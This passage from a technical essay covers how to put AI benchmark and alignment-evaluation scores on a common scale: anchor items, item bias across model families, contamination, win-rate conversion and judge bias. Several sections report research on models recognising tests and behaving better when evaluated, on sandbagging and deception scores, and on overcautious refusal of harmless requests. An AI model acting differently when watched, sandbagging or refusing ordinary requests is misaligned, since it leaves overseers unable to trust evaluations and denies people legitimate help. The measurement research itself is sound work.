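If the factor is real, a broad set of anchors could place new models on a rough overall scale even when the mix of new scenarios changes a little. But an evaluator still couldn't substitute one behaviour for another. Strategic deception had a correlation of 0.96 with the factor, but sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) had a correlation of only 0.23, so the factor accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in sandbagging. Self-preservation had a correlation of −0.11, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing about it from anchors for other behaviours.

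The pattern could also have several causes. Developers who train against one fault probably train against others too, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge, and future developers may divide their efforts differently. Scores on the factor correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capabilities. One judge scored everything, so a bias towards a certain writing style could have pushed all 37 scores in the same direction. The sample of 24 models is also small for 37 behaviours, so Petrova and Burden want the result replicated.

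A study with more models found less evidence of a single common factor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous, so models that scored well on one kind of benchmark tended to score badly on the other. The two studies used different models, items and scoring methods, so both could be right about their own data.

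This trade-off can easily mislead an evaluator. Suppose a test is half harmful requests and half harmless ones. Last year's model refused 80% of the harmful requests and answered 90% of the harmless ones, for a score of 85%. This year's model is stricter. It refuses 90% and answers 70%, for a score of 80%. If all the anchors are harmful requests, the model appears to have improved by ten points.

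A benchmark's label is an unreliable guide to what it measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyzed 100 models on 16 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that is usually counted as a safety benchmark. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Using BBQ items as anchors would therefore make a model that reasons better look safer.

The cautious approach is to link each behaviour separately, but that takes many scenarios. Petrova and Burden had about 24 per behaviour. The exam boards' rule of thumb is to use a fifth of the test as anchors, which would give only five per behaviour, so one bad anchor would have a large effect on the link.

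### Items that favour some models

A test of a single behaviour can still contain items that suit some models better than others. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test takers from different groups have the same overall level of the trait being tested but different chances of doing well on an item. For example, two families of models may be equally honest overall, but if one was trained on many conversations about medical mistakes, it will do better on an honesty scenario set in a hospital.

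In the Rasch model, DIF adds a term $\delta_{i,f}$ for item *i* and family *f*:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i+\delta_{i,f})}}$$

For models whose level equals the item's difficulty, a $\delta$ of +0.5 for one family and −0.5 for the other changes the chances from 50% to 62% and 38%. If such an item is an anchor, the link between two versions depends on which family supplied the data. This breaks the requirement that a conversion be the same in every population.

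In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how much DIF matters for rankings, using five capability benchmarks and five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). For each item, they measured the gap between the most and least favoured families after adjusting for the models' abilities. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To keep the test fair, they chose the items using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another.

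Overall, the rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places. Pairs whose members had been within one percentage point of each other switched much more often. The table shows how many of these close pairs switched, and how many switched when a random half of the items was used instead.

| Benchmark | Half with least DIF | Random half |
|---|---|---|
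| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, then, the choice of items determined which model ranked higher in many close pairs. Close pairs within the same family also switched order more often than chance would predict, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. Alignment scenarios could have more DIF than these tests, because developers differ more in the behaviour they train for than in the answers they accept as correct for a maths problem.

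No family gained on every benchmark, so a fixed correction for each family would not work. Items with DIF are also hard to spot by reading them. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items without knowing which group each item came from, and no topic or style reliably distinguished the groups. An evaluator therefore needs response data from several families to find such items.

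### Anchors that become easier

An anchor item must keep the same difficulty from one version to the next. Leaks are a familiar threat to this, because a model trained on an old scenario may handle it well without behaving any better elsewhere.

Contamination is hard to measure by comparing models from before and after a test's release, because newer models are usually more capable as well, and there may be no clean models, meaning ones that could not have trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined a dataset of 12 models in which nine of eleven benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly clean. They therefore compared each model's scores on original questions and on paraphrases. A model with the skill should do equally well on both, while one that has memorised the originals should do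 better on those.

Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjusting for differences in difficulty. Models that had seen only the legitimate training questions showed no such advantage. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the originals and on the paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that leakage mostly raises all scores together and rarely changes the order of the models.

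That is reassuring for a leaderboard but not for a comparison across years. If every new model has seen the anchors and no old model had, a uniform gain from that exposure looks like progress. The study can't show how large the gain is, because the adjustment would remove any benefit that the Llama 2 baseline shared with the other models.

Alignment scenarios can also become easier because models recognise them as tests and may then behave better than they would in real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size in several open-weight families. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

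The effect is hard to separate from real improvement. In one kind of test, researchers give a model a transcript of misaligned behaviour as if it were the model's own and check whether the model continues the behaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons why a model might do better. It may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the researchers want to measure, but it may also detect that it didn't write the transcript or that it is being tested.

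In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Its researchers distinguished clues that come from poor staging, such as an implausible user or an obviously planted temptation, from clues that belong to the task itself, such as access to secret information. Removing the second kind would also remove the behaviour the scenario is meant to provoke, so they changed only the staging. They added specific names and places, deleted phrases that implied a lack of oversight, and made temptations subtler and moved them to later in the conversation.

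The rewriting alone cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned the test by a median of 22%, the realism filter alone cut it by 37%, and the two together cut it by 47%. These figures include only awareness that a model put into words. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to have fallen too but had no firm evidence of how much.

The experiment's design is useful for linking because Anthropic ran the same ten models with and without the changes, using the same two auditors and three judges. NAEP similarly ran its old and new reading tests side by side in 1988. Rates of misaligned behaviour were broadly similar for most models, but some models missed the better-hidden temptations, so a rewritten scenario has to count as a new item even if it keeps its old title. Evaluators must therefore choose between keeping a scenario that may become easier to recognise and rewriting it, which means it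 can no longer serve as an anchor.

### How a few bad anchors affect every model

Suppose an evaluation has ten anchor items, each with a difficulty of 0 on the old scale. Three new models with real levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 take it. Three of the anchors have leaked and are now two units easier for all three models. An analyst who doesn't know this holds the old difficulties fixed and estimates each model's level from its pass rate on all ten items.

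| Real level | Seven sound anchors | Three leaked anchors | All ten | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 61% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 71% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 80% | 1.37 |

Every estimate is about 0.4 too high. The order is still right, so nothing looks wrong on a leaderboard.

The error then spreads to the new items. For example, the middle model passes half the time on a new scenario whose real difficulty is 0.5. The analyst puts that model's level at 0.91 and so records the scenario's difficulty as about 0.9. The next year, a fourth model is tested only on the new scenarios. Its real level is 0.5, but the analyst estimates it at about 0.9, which corresponds to a 71% pass rate on the original anchors instead of the true 62%. The fourth model appears to have improved, even though it had no exposure to the leaked scenarios. Dropping the leaked anchors now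 won't help unless the analyst also recalculates the difficulty of every item linked through them.

The analyst can find the problem by checking each anchor separately. At its estimated level of 0.47, the weakest of the three models should pass each anchor 61% of the time, but it passes seven of them 50% of the time and three of them 88% of the time. The other two models show the same split. The analyst removes the three outliers, estimates again and gets the correct level of 0. Psychometricians call this purification and repeat it until no anchor stands out.

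As with exams, linking fails if most of the anchor items change together. Test awareness is particularly likely to cause this, because the same clues can appear in many scenarios.

Purification can also remove evidence of real progress. If the three outliers were the only anchors about sycophancy, and developers had successfully trained their models against sycophancy, the pass rates would look the same. To tell the difference, an evaluator can write a new twin for each anchor, with the same temptation in a different setting. Real progress would show up on both. Suppose the old models pass 60% of the anchors and 55% of the twins, and the new models pass 80% and 65%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, so about 10 of the 20 points gained on the anchors don't carry over to the twins.

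The old models' results matter here because a twin may be harder than the original. In Xiao and Cheng's data, clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag questions than on the originals. Paraphrases can also leak, and Xiao and Cheng detected models trained on them only when they compared those models' scores with scores on newly written questions. A twin also offers little protection against test awareness, since a model may recognise both versions as tests.

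### Few models, many of them related

All these methods need data from many test takers. The state mathematics test in the previous section had about 200,000 students per grade each year, while Anthropic's comparison in Petri 2.0 had ten models.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. Some standard estimation methods didn't work on very large benchmarks. Others did, but gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item values well.

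Similar problems occur in real data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and used the first to find the 25 items on a harmful-request benchmark that best separated strict models from lenient ones. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. In *Growing Pains*, 25 models were enough to calibrate the items on MMLU, but calibrating those on the Open LLM Leaderboard took about 100.

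Many of the available models are also related. Developers release one model in several sizes, build on each other's weights and train on each other's outputs, so a hundred models may provide much less information than a hundred unrelated students. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dealt with this by choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

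A model can answer the same item many times. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used this advantage in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* to calibrate anchors with only nine models, each of which answered every item 40 times. Three of their four tests cover behaviour that a judge scores: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, and resisting sycophancy. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, fixed the item difficulties, and later placed new models on the same scale.

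To see how much the scale depended on any one model, they left out each of the nine in turn. The typical item's difficulty moved by about 0.1 units, but one item in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52 units, depending on the test. These movements were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were right. Yet the estimated level of the omitted model never changed by more than 0.08, because errors in single items largely cancelled out over hundreds of anchors. This was a fairly mild check, because the nine models came from only four families, so leaving out one Gemma model still left two others.

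Five models from new families were a harder test. On refusing harmful requests, the original nine models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, and three of the five new ones scored above that range. The highest, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 3.60 on the full set of anchors and 4.91 on a shorter selection. Hardly any anchors were difficult enough to place it accurately.

### Choosing, retiring and protecting anchors

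Anchors need a range of difficulties, as in exams. Habba and colleagues found that picking the items that separate models most sharply gave clearly larger errors than picking typical items from each group, because the sharpest items cluster in a narrow range of difficulty. Items that every model passes or every model fails are no use. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one of their nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time.

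Anchors also need correct scoring. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models did worse, which often means that the answer key is wrong. They checked the 200 most suspicious of about 21,000 items against the consensus of several strong models, and 95% had a wrong key. The equivalent in an alignment scenario would be a rubric that fails good behaviour. Mislabelled items can also help detect leaks. One model they tested agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, perhaps because it had trained on the benchmark or on data derived from it.

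An evaluator should retire an anchor when its twin or an item-by-item check shows that it has changed, and then recalculate every link that used it. It helps to introduce replacements early and run them alongside the old anchors for a round or two, so the evaluator can calibrate them while most of the old set is still sound.

Keeping anchors secret protects them from leaks. Computerised exams also limit how often each question appears because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, a question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. Evaluators of language models have less control over who sees their anchors, because if a model runs only on its developer's servers, every test sends the anchors to the developer.

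However, secrecy makes results harder to check. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs public data on individual items, because averages hide flaws in a test. Petri's scenarios are public, so anyone can repeat an audit, but any developer can also train on them. Ai2 warns that someone could use its item statistics to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass, but it considers the transparency worth that risk.

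As a compromise, an evaluator could keep current anchors private and publish each one when retiring it, along with all the recorded responses and scores. Outsiders could then check past links and look for anchors that had become easier. They would still have to trust the evaluator on the most recent models, whose scores matter most for release decisions.

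## Can win rates against different reference models be put on one scale?

Anchor items keep the questions the same across versions of a test, but a win rate also depends on an opponent. If evaluators replace the reference model, a target model's score changes even though its answers don't. Converting old win rates to the new scale takes little more than one extra comparison, between the old reference and the new one. The conversion assumes that a single number describes each model's strength and that the judge stays the same. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, however, the judge changed along with the reference.

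### How the references changed

AlpacaEval's scale first changed while the reference model stayed the same. An earlier project, AlpacaFarm, also compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but it cut answers off at 300 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). For *AlpacaEval*, the developers raised the limit to 2,000 and regenerated the reference answers, and they warn that the two sets of results are not comparable. Keeping the reference fixed therefore requires reusing the same answers, since the same model can write different ones.

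On 3 January 2024 the developers made GPT-4 Turbo the new reference model and also the judge, replacing GPT-4 in that role. They wrote a new prompt that made the judge answer with a single token, and the software began to record the probability of that token instead of a plain win or loss. A verdict that favors a model 60 to 40 now counts as 0.6 of a win. Tatsu-lab's *Releases* lists the weighted win rates and AlpacaEval 2.0 under the same release, 0.5.0. The new version was the default, so anyone who updated the software and ran the same command got a score on a different scale. Ten weeks later, a correction for answer length also became the default.

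Arena-Hard-Auto started in April 2024. Its README lists an early version of GPT-4 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Version 2.0 followed in spring 2025, going by the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, with new prompts and a separate reference for each kind of prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores of exactly 50.0 for o3-mini on the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, which is what a reference scores against itself. The judge can also differ between users, because the documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default, as Yorke (2026) points out in *Behind Aggregate Scores*.

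| Version | Prompts | Reference model | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (2023) | 805 instructions | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (January 2024) | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (April 2024) | 500 hard | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (spring 2025) | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 |

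Suppose for now that only the reference model changes, while the prompts and the judge stay the same. Neither of the two big updates changed the reference alone, but the conversion is easiest to understand in this case.

### Converting a win rate

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor one strength $s$ and predicts wins from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

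This is the Rasch model with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. The log-odds of a win are simply $s_i-s_j$. If A is a target model, O the old reference and N the new one, then

$$s_A-s_N=(s_A-s_O)-(s_N-s_O)$$

The first bracket is A's log-odds against the old reference, which the old leaderboard already provides. The second bracket is the missing constant, which evaluators estimate by having the judge compare the new reference's answers with the old reference's. This constant is the same for every model on the old leaderboard, so comparing the two references once is enough to convert all their scores.

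Suppose A beats the old reference 73% of the time and the new reference beats the old one 88% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 and ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. The difference is −1.00, which converts to an expected win rate of about 27% for A against the new reference.

In terms of the function *g* from the first section, which turns an old score into a new one, the conversion is

$$g(p)=\frac{p}{p+r\,(1-p)}$$

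where *r* is the new reference's odds of beating the old one, here 0.88/0.12 = 7.33. This function is increasing, so the models keep their order, but the gaps between them change. Subtracting percentage points would give wrong answers. The new reference itself drops from 88% to 50%, a fall of 38 points, but taking 38 points off every model would leave A with 35% and give a model that used to score 30% an impossible −8%. The formula gives that model 5.5%.

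Win rates can be put on one scale only if the published scores are plain shares of wins, and often they aren't. Yorke notes that Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. A model with 60 slight wins and 40 strong losses has a win rate of 60%, but under this weighting it scores 60 out of 180, or 33%. Evaluators should rescore the individual verdicts from both versions with the same rule.

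### How precise is the result?

With *n* comparisons and a win rate of *p*, the log-odds have a variance of about 1/(*np*(1−*p*)). For 500 comparisons, that is 0.0101 at 73% and 0.0189 at 88%. If the two errors are independent, the variances add to 0.0291, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.17. Its 95% range is −1.33 to −0.66, which corresponds to win rates of 21% to 34%.

The errors are probably not independent, because both comparisons use the same 500 prompts and the same answers from the old reference. When the old reference's answer is poor, both A and the new reference are likely to beat it. Errors shared by both comparisons cancel in the subtraction, so the true range is probably a little narrower. An analyst can estimate it by resampling whole prompts and repeating the calculation each time.

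Comparing A with the new reference directly would be even more precise, with 500 comparisons giving a range of about 23% to 31%. If A's old answers were saved and the prompts haven't changed, the judge can make this comparison, so there is little reason to convert. Conversion is for cases where only the win rate was saved.

Errors build up along a chain of references, as they do in yearly exams. If evaluators replace the reference nine times, and each new one beats the last in 88% of 500 comparisons, each link has a standard error of 0.138 in log-odds and the whole chain has one of 0.138 × √9 = 0.41. A model as strong as the latest reference could then come out anywhere from 31% to 69%. If evaluators keep the answers of the first few references, they can compare new references with more than one of them and so skip links.

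Evaluators can also use bridging models, which have results against both references. Each bridging model gives one estimate of the gap between the references, calculated as its log-odds of winning against the old reference minus its log-odds of winning against the new one. The table adds three such models to the example, again with 500 comparisons for each win rate.

| Source of the estimate | Against old reference | Against new reference | Estimated gap | Standard error |
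|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reference against old | 88% | – | 1.99 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 60% | 17% | 1.99 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 80% | 36% | 1.96 | 0.15 |
| Model D | 92% | 80% | 1.06 | 0.20 |

The first three estimates agree. If their errors are independent, their weighted average has a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.14. That narrows the range for A only slightly, to 22–33%, because most of the remaining error comes from A's own 500 comparisons with the old reference.

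Bridging models are more valuable as a test of the assumption. If $c_k$ are the estimated gaps, $v_k$ their variances and $\bar c$ their weighted average, then

$$Q=\sum_k \frac{(c_k-\bar c)^2}{v_k}$$

should be below about 7.8 in 95% of cases when four independent estimates differ only by chance. Here it is 18.4, almost entirely because of model D, which does much better against the new reference than its strength predicts. D may be unusually good at the kind of prompt where the new reference is weak, or the judge may like D's style. An analyst who had only the direct comparison would have converted D's 92% to 61%, not 80%, and would have had no way of noticing the error.

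### Arena's fixed score of 1114

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no single reference model. Its operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes between pairs of models and report each model's strength on a scale like that of chess ratings. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points on this scale, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ability in item response theory, so the operators fix one model's score and calculate the others relative to it. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyses votes up to July 2025, they set the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, to 1114 every time they calculated the leaderboard.

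Fixing Mixtral's score only sets the origin of the scale, although LMArena writes that it makes scores comparable across periods. Suppose that voters come to prefer longer answers and that Mixtral drops 30 points relative to all the other models as a result. Because Mixtral's score is fixed, every other score rises by 30 points instead. The other models would all appear to improve, although none had changed. Fixing one model's score is like using a single anchor item and assuming that its difficulty never changes.

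Prompts and voting procedures can change as well as voters' tastes. LMArena found that hard prompts and coding had become a larger share of the total. In May 2025, a new interface let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that received the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model, so their scores depended partly on which other models were on the site.

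The operators changed the method again in May 2026, when they began to count votes from ordinary chats that they had turned into battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These chats brought longer and harder prompts but also two new biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier turns came from its own developer. The operators added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit and warned that some scores would shift slightly as they added older votes.

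It is unclear whether Mixtral still sets the origin of the scale. The changelog entries from late April to October 2026 describe several method changes, but none mentions Mixtral or a replacement. One drawback of keeping an old model in this role is that it gets no new votes if the site no longer offers it to voters, so its position relative to the newest models depends on a chain of old comparisons.

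### When one strength per model isn't enough

Bradley–Terry implies that preferences are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C, by a margin that the other two win rates determine. Win rates can break this rule even if the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding, writing and maths prompts, and the judge always ranks three models like this:

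| Prompt type | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Maths | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B in coding and maths, B beats model C in coding and writing, and C beats A in writing and maths. The preferences form a circle, with each model winning two thirds of its comparisons against the one it beats. If B is the reference, A scores 67% and C scores 33%. If A is the reference, C scores 67% and B scores 33%, so A and C swap places. No single strength score per model can reproduce this pattern, and a Bradley–Terry fit to all three pairs would rate the models equal.

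Full circles may be rare, but specialisation can make a conversion wrong even without them. If half the prompts in the earlier example are coding and half are writing, A might beat the old reference 95% of the time in coding and 51% in writing, an average of 73%. The new reference might beat the old one 81% of the time in coding and 95% in writing, an average of 88%. These averages are the same as before, so they still convert to a 27% win rate for A against the new reference. But if Bradley–Terry holds within each subject, A beats the new reference 82% of the time in coding and 5% in writing, an average of 43%. That is well outside the range of 21% to 34%, which allows for chance but not for a wrong statistical model.

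Arena-Hard v2.0 shows how much strengths can depend on the subject. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports nearly equal scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on hard prompts (51.1 and 51.3), but scores of 75.7 and 50.0 on creative writing. The two sets of prompts use different references, but under Bradley–Terry the reference cancels out of any difference between two target models, so it can't explain the gap in creative writing. If the scores behave like win rates, the most likely explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash is much stronger at creative writing. Converting each subject separately would avoid this problem but leave fewer comparisons per link.

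*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) found that LLM judges had non-transitive preferences, so a ranking could depend on which model served as the reference. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) reports that Wang et al. (2025) also found violations of transitivity, as well as disagreements between the scores a judge gave to single answers and its verdicts on pairs.

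Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how the choice of reference model affects rankings. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making more than 866,000 comparisons. The researchers then used each model in turn as the only reference and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model held perfectly, every reference would produce the same ranking, apart from chance differences.

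With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from the best reference, Gemma 3 27B, had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, which means the two rankings ordered 5 of 231 pairs of models differently. For the worst reference, o3, the correlation was 0.818, or 21 pairs ordered differently. The average was 0.901, or about 11 pairs.

Some of this comes from chance rather than non-transitivity, and some from o3 winning so often that most comparisons with it revealed little about the other models. A reference of middling strength reduces the second problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that transitivity fails on individual prompts but argue that it holds well enough on average over hundreds of them. Their results support this for ranks but are weaker evidence for converted win rates, which could be several points off even when the ranking stays the same.

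### Comparing every pair

One remedy is to compare every model with every other in a round-robin and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, so that no single opponent decides the ranking. Xu and colleagues tried this with 20 models and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. With a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, which is 0.04 higher than AlpacaEval's with the same correction. The length correction mattered more than the round-robin, which reached only 0.68 without it.

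Comparing all pairs also had only a modest benefit in the larger study. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it gave a correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking, compared with an average of 0.480 for a single reference. Some single references did better than comparing all pairs, although the best of 22 will look good partly by luck. The choice of reference still matters, since the correlation fell to 0.324 with o3 as the reference.

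With 22 models and 750 prompts, one judge has to make 173,250 comparisons in a round-robin, but only about 16,500 if every model is compared with a single reference. The round-robin total also grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Xu and colleagues therefore designed SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons and chooses opponents as it goes along. It performed almost as well as the full round-robin.

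A round-robin doesn't make preferences transitive, though. It averages over the opponents, so the result depends on which models are included. In the example with the circle, all three models win half of their comparisons. If a near-copy of B is added, A's average rises to 56%, because A now has two opponents that it usually beats, and C's average falls to 44%. If developers release many similar models in one year, other models' scores can rise or fall without any change in their answers. Keeping a fixed group of old models as opponents prevents this, but only until the group becomes too weak to be useful.

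### Correcting for length and style

Judges tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, which distorts a conversion if the old and new references write in different styles. A model may beat a terse reference just by writing longer answers. If the new reference also writes long answers, the model loses that advantage, and its score will fall further than its strength predicts.

The length correction in *AlpacaEval* extends the Bradley–Terry idea. For target model *m*, reference *b* and prompt *i*, it fits a regression of roughly this form:

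$$\text{log-odds}=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_m\,h(\ell_{m,i}-\ell_{b,i})+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_i$$

The first term is the difference in strength. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, through an increasing function *h* with $h(0)=0$. The third lets models differ in how they cope with harder instructions. To get the corrected win rate, the software sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted preferences over all prompts.

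AlpacaEval's developers report that the correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98 and cut the effect of asking a model for longer or shorter answers from about 21% to about 6% on their measure. The fitted regression can also predict a model's win rate against a reference it was never compared with, because the first and third terms are differences between the target and the reference. These predictions at least have the right form, in that a model scores 50% against itself and the two win rates in any pair add up to 100%. They still assume that the judge stays the same and that length is the only aspect of style that needs correction.

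Arena-Hard-Auto has a similar correction that also covers formatting such as headings. In the README's lists, applying it lowers o1-mini's score from 92.0 to 79.3 and moves the model from first place to fourth. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from 85.2 to 86.4 and takes first place. The reference model scores 50 in both lists, so readers can't tell from a single score which list it came from.

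The style correction can also change the scale by accident. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that Arena-Hard's software estimates the effect of style from whichever judgments are stored on the user's computer. On the official leaderboard for version 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 scores 58.0 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scores 43.5. Running the recommended script locally gave 50.1 and 35.6. Both models lost about 8 points although the prompts, answers, reference and judge were the same. Without the correction, their scores were 48.0 and 38.1 in every environment tested.

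A correction that depends on other models' data has to stay fixed, just as an old item's difficulty does. Evaluators can estimate the effect of style once, publish the coefficients and apply them unchanged to later models. If they re-estimate the coefficients, they also need to recalculate the old scores.

### Separating the reference from the judge

The conversion so far relied on a single judge. Suppose A scored 73% against the old reference with the old judge and scores 30% against the new reference with the new judge. The change in log-odds is −1.84. The new reference might be stronger by 1.84, with the change of judge having no effect. It might also be stronger by 2.84, with the new judge favouring A by 1.00 more than the old one did. Any two effects that add up to −1.84 fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same two kinds would not show which pair is correct.

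AlpacaEval's "gpt4" entry fell from 95.3% to 23.6%, a change of −4.18 in log-odds, when both the reference model and the judge changed. If the new reference, GPT-4 Turbo, caused the whole fall, it should beat the old one, text-davinci-003, 98.5% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the new judge, so it was comparing other models' answers with its own. If it favoured its own style, some of the fall came from the judge. *AlpacaEval* reports that three different judges ranked a subset of the models in the same order, and that Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. These results make a large bias less likely, but judges can rank models in the same order and still give them different win rates.

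To separate the effects, evaluators can score a few models under all four combinations of reference and judge. For A, the results might be:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old reference** | 73% (0.99) | 80% (1.39) |
| **New reference** | 27% (−0.99) | 30% (−0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are log-odds. With the old judge (first column), changing the reference lowers A's log-odds by 1.99. With the old reference (first row), changing the judge raises them by 0.39. If the two effects were independent, the last cell would be 0.99 − 1.99 + 0.39 = −0.60 (with rounding), or 35%. The observed score is 30%, which is 0.24 lower in log-odds. This difference is an interaction between judge and reference, meaning that the gap between the two references, measured by A's results against each, is wider under the new judge than under the old one.

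One model isn't enough to establish an interaction this small. With 500 comparisons in each cell, the interaction's standard error is about 0.21. Averaging over ten models would reduce that to about 0.07 at best, and the actual figure would be larger because all ten are compared with the same reference answers. A consistent interaction across models would suggest that the reference is the cause, while one that appeared only for certain models would suggest that the judge scores some developers' models differently.

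The second kind is a real possibility for Arena-Hard v2.0. *RLBFF* points out that the seven models GPT-4.1 rated highest all came from OpenAI, its own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, although human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked them 1st and 34th. The reference for hard prompts, o3-mini, is also an OpenAI model. If GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's style, the bias lowers other developers' win rates but largely cancels out when the target is also from OpenAI. A single constant can't correct for that, so the models in such a test should come from several developers.

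If the interaction is negligible and the reference affects every model similarly, evaluators can convert old scores in two steps, one for the reference and one for the judge. The judge step may need more than a constant, since a new judge can change the scale in more complicated ways. If the interaction is large, evaluators should report the old and new results as separate series or rerun the important old models under the new setup.

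The extra work is fairly small. Evaluators usually have results for the old reference with the old judge, and they need results for the new reference with the new judge anyway. That leaves only the old reference with the new judge and the new reference with the old judge. For ten models and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, these two combinations require 16,100 comparisons, which would have cost roughly $160 at early 2024 prices. Arena-Hard v2.0 also changed the prompts, so separating all three changes would take eight combinations. In either case, evaluators have to run the missing combinations before the old judge is retired, because some of them need new verdicts from it.

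## What happens when nearly every model scores at the top?

Evaluators often replace a reference model or a set of scenarios because scores have bunched at one end of the scale, as when GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons on the first AlpacaEval. This is called a ceiling effect, and it makes models hard to tell apart because most of them score near the best possible value. For a rate of bad behaviour, the best possible value is zero, so the scores bunch near zero.

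### How much one comparison reveals

Inverting the variance of the log-odds from the previous section, 1/(*np*(1−*p*)), gives what statisticians call the information. Each of the *n* comparisons contributes

$$I = p(1-p)$$

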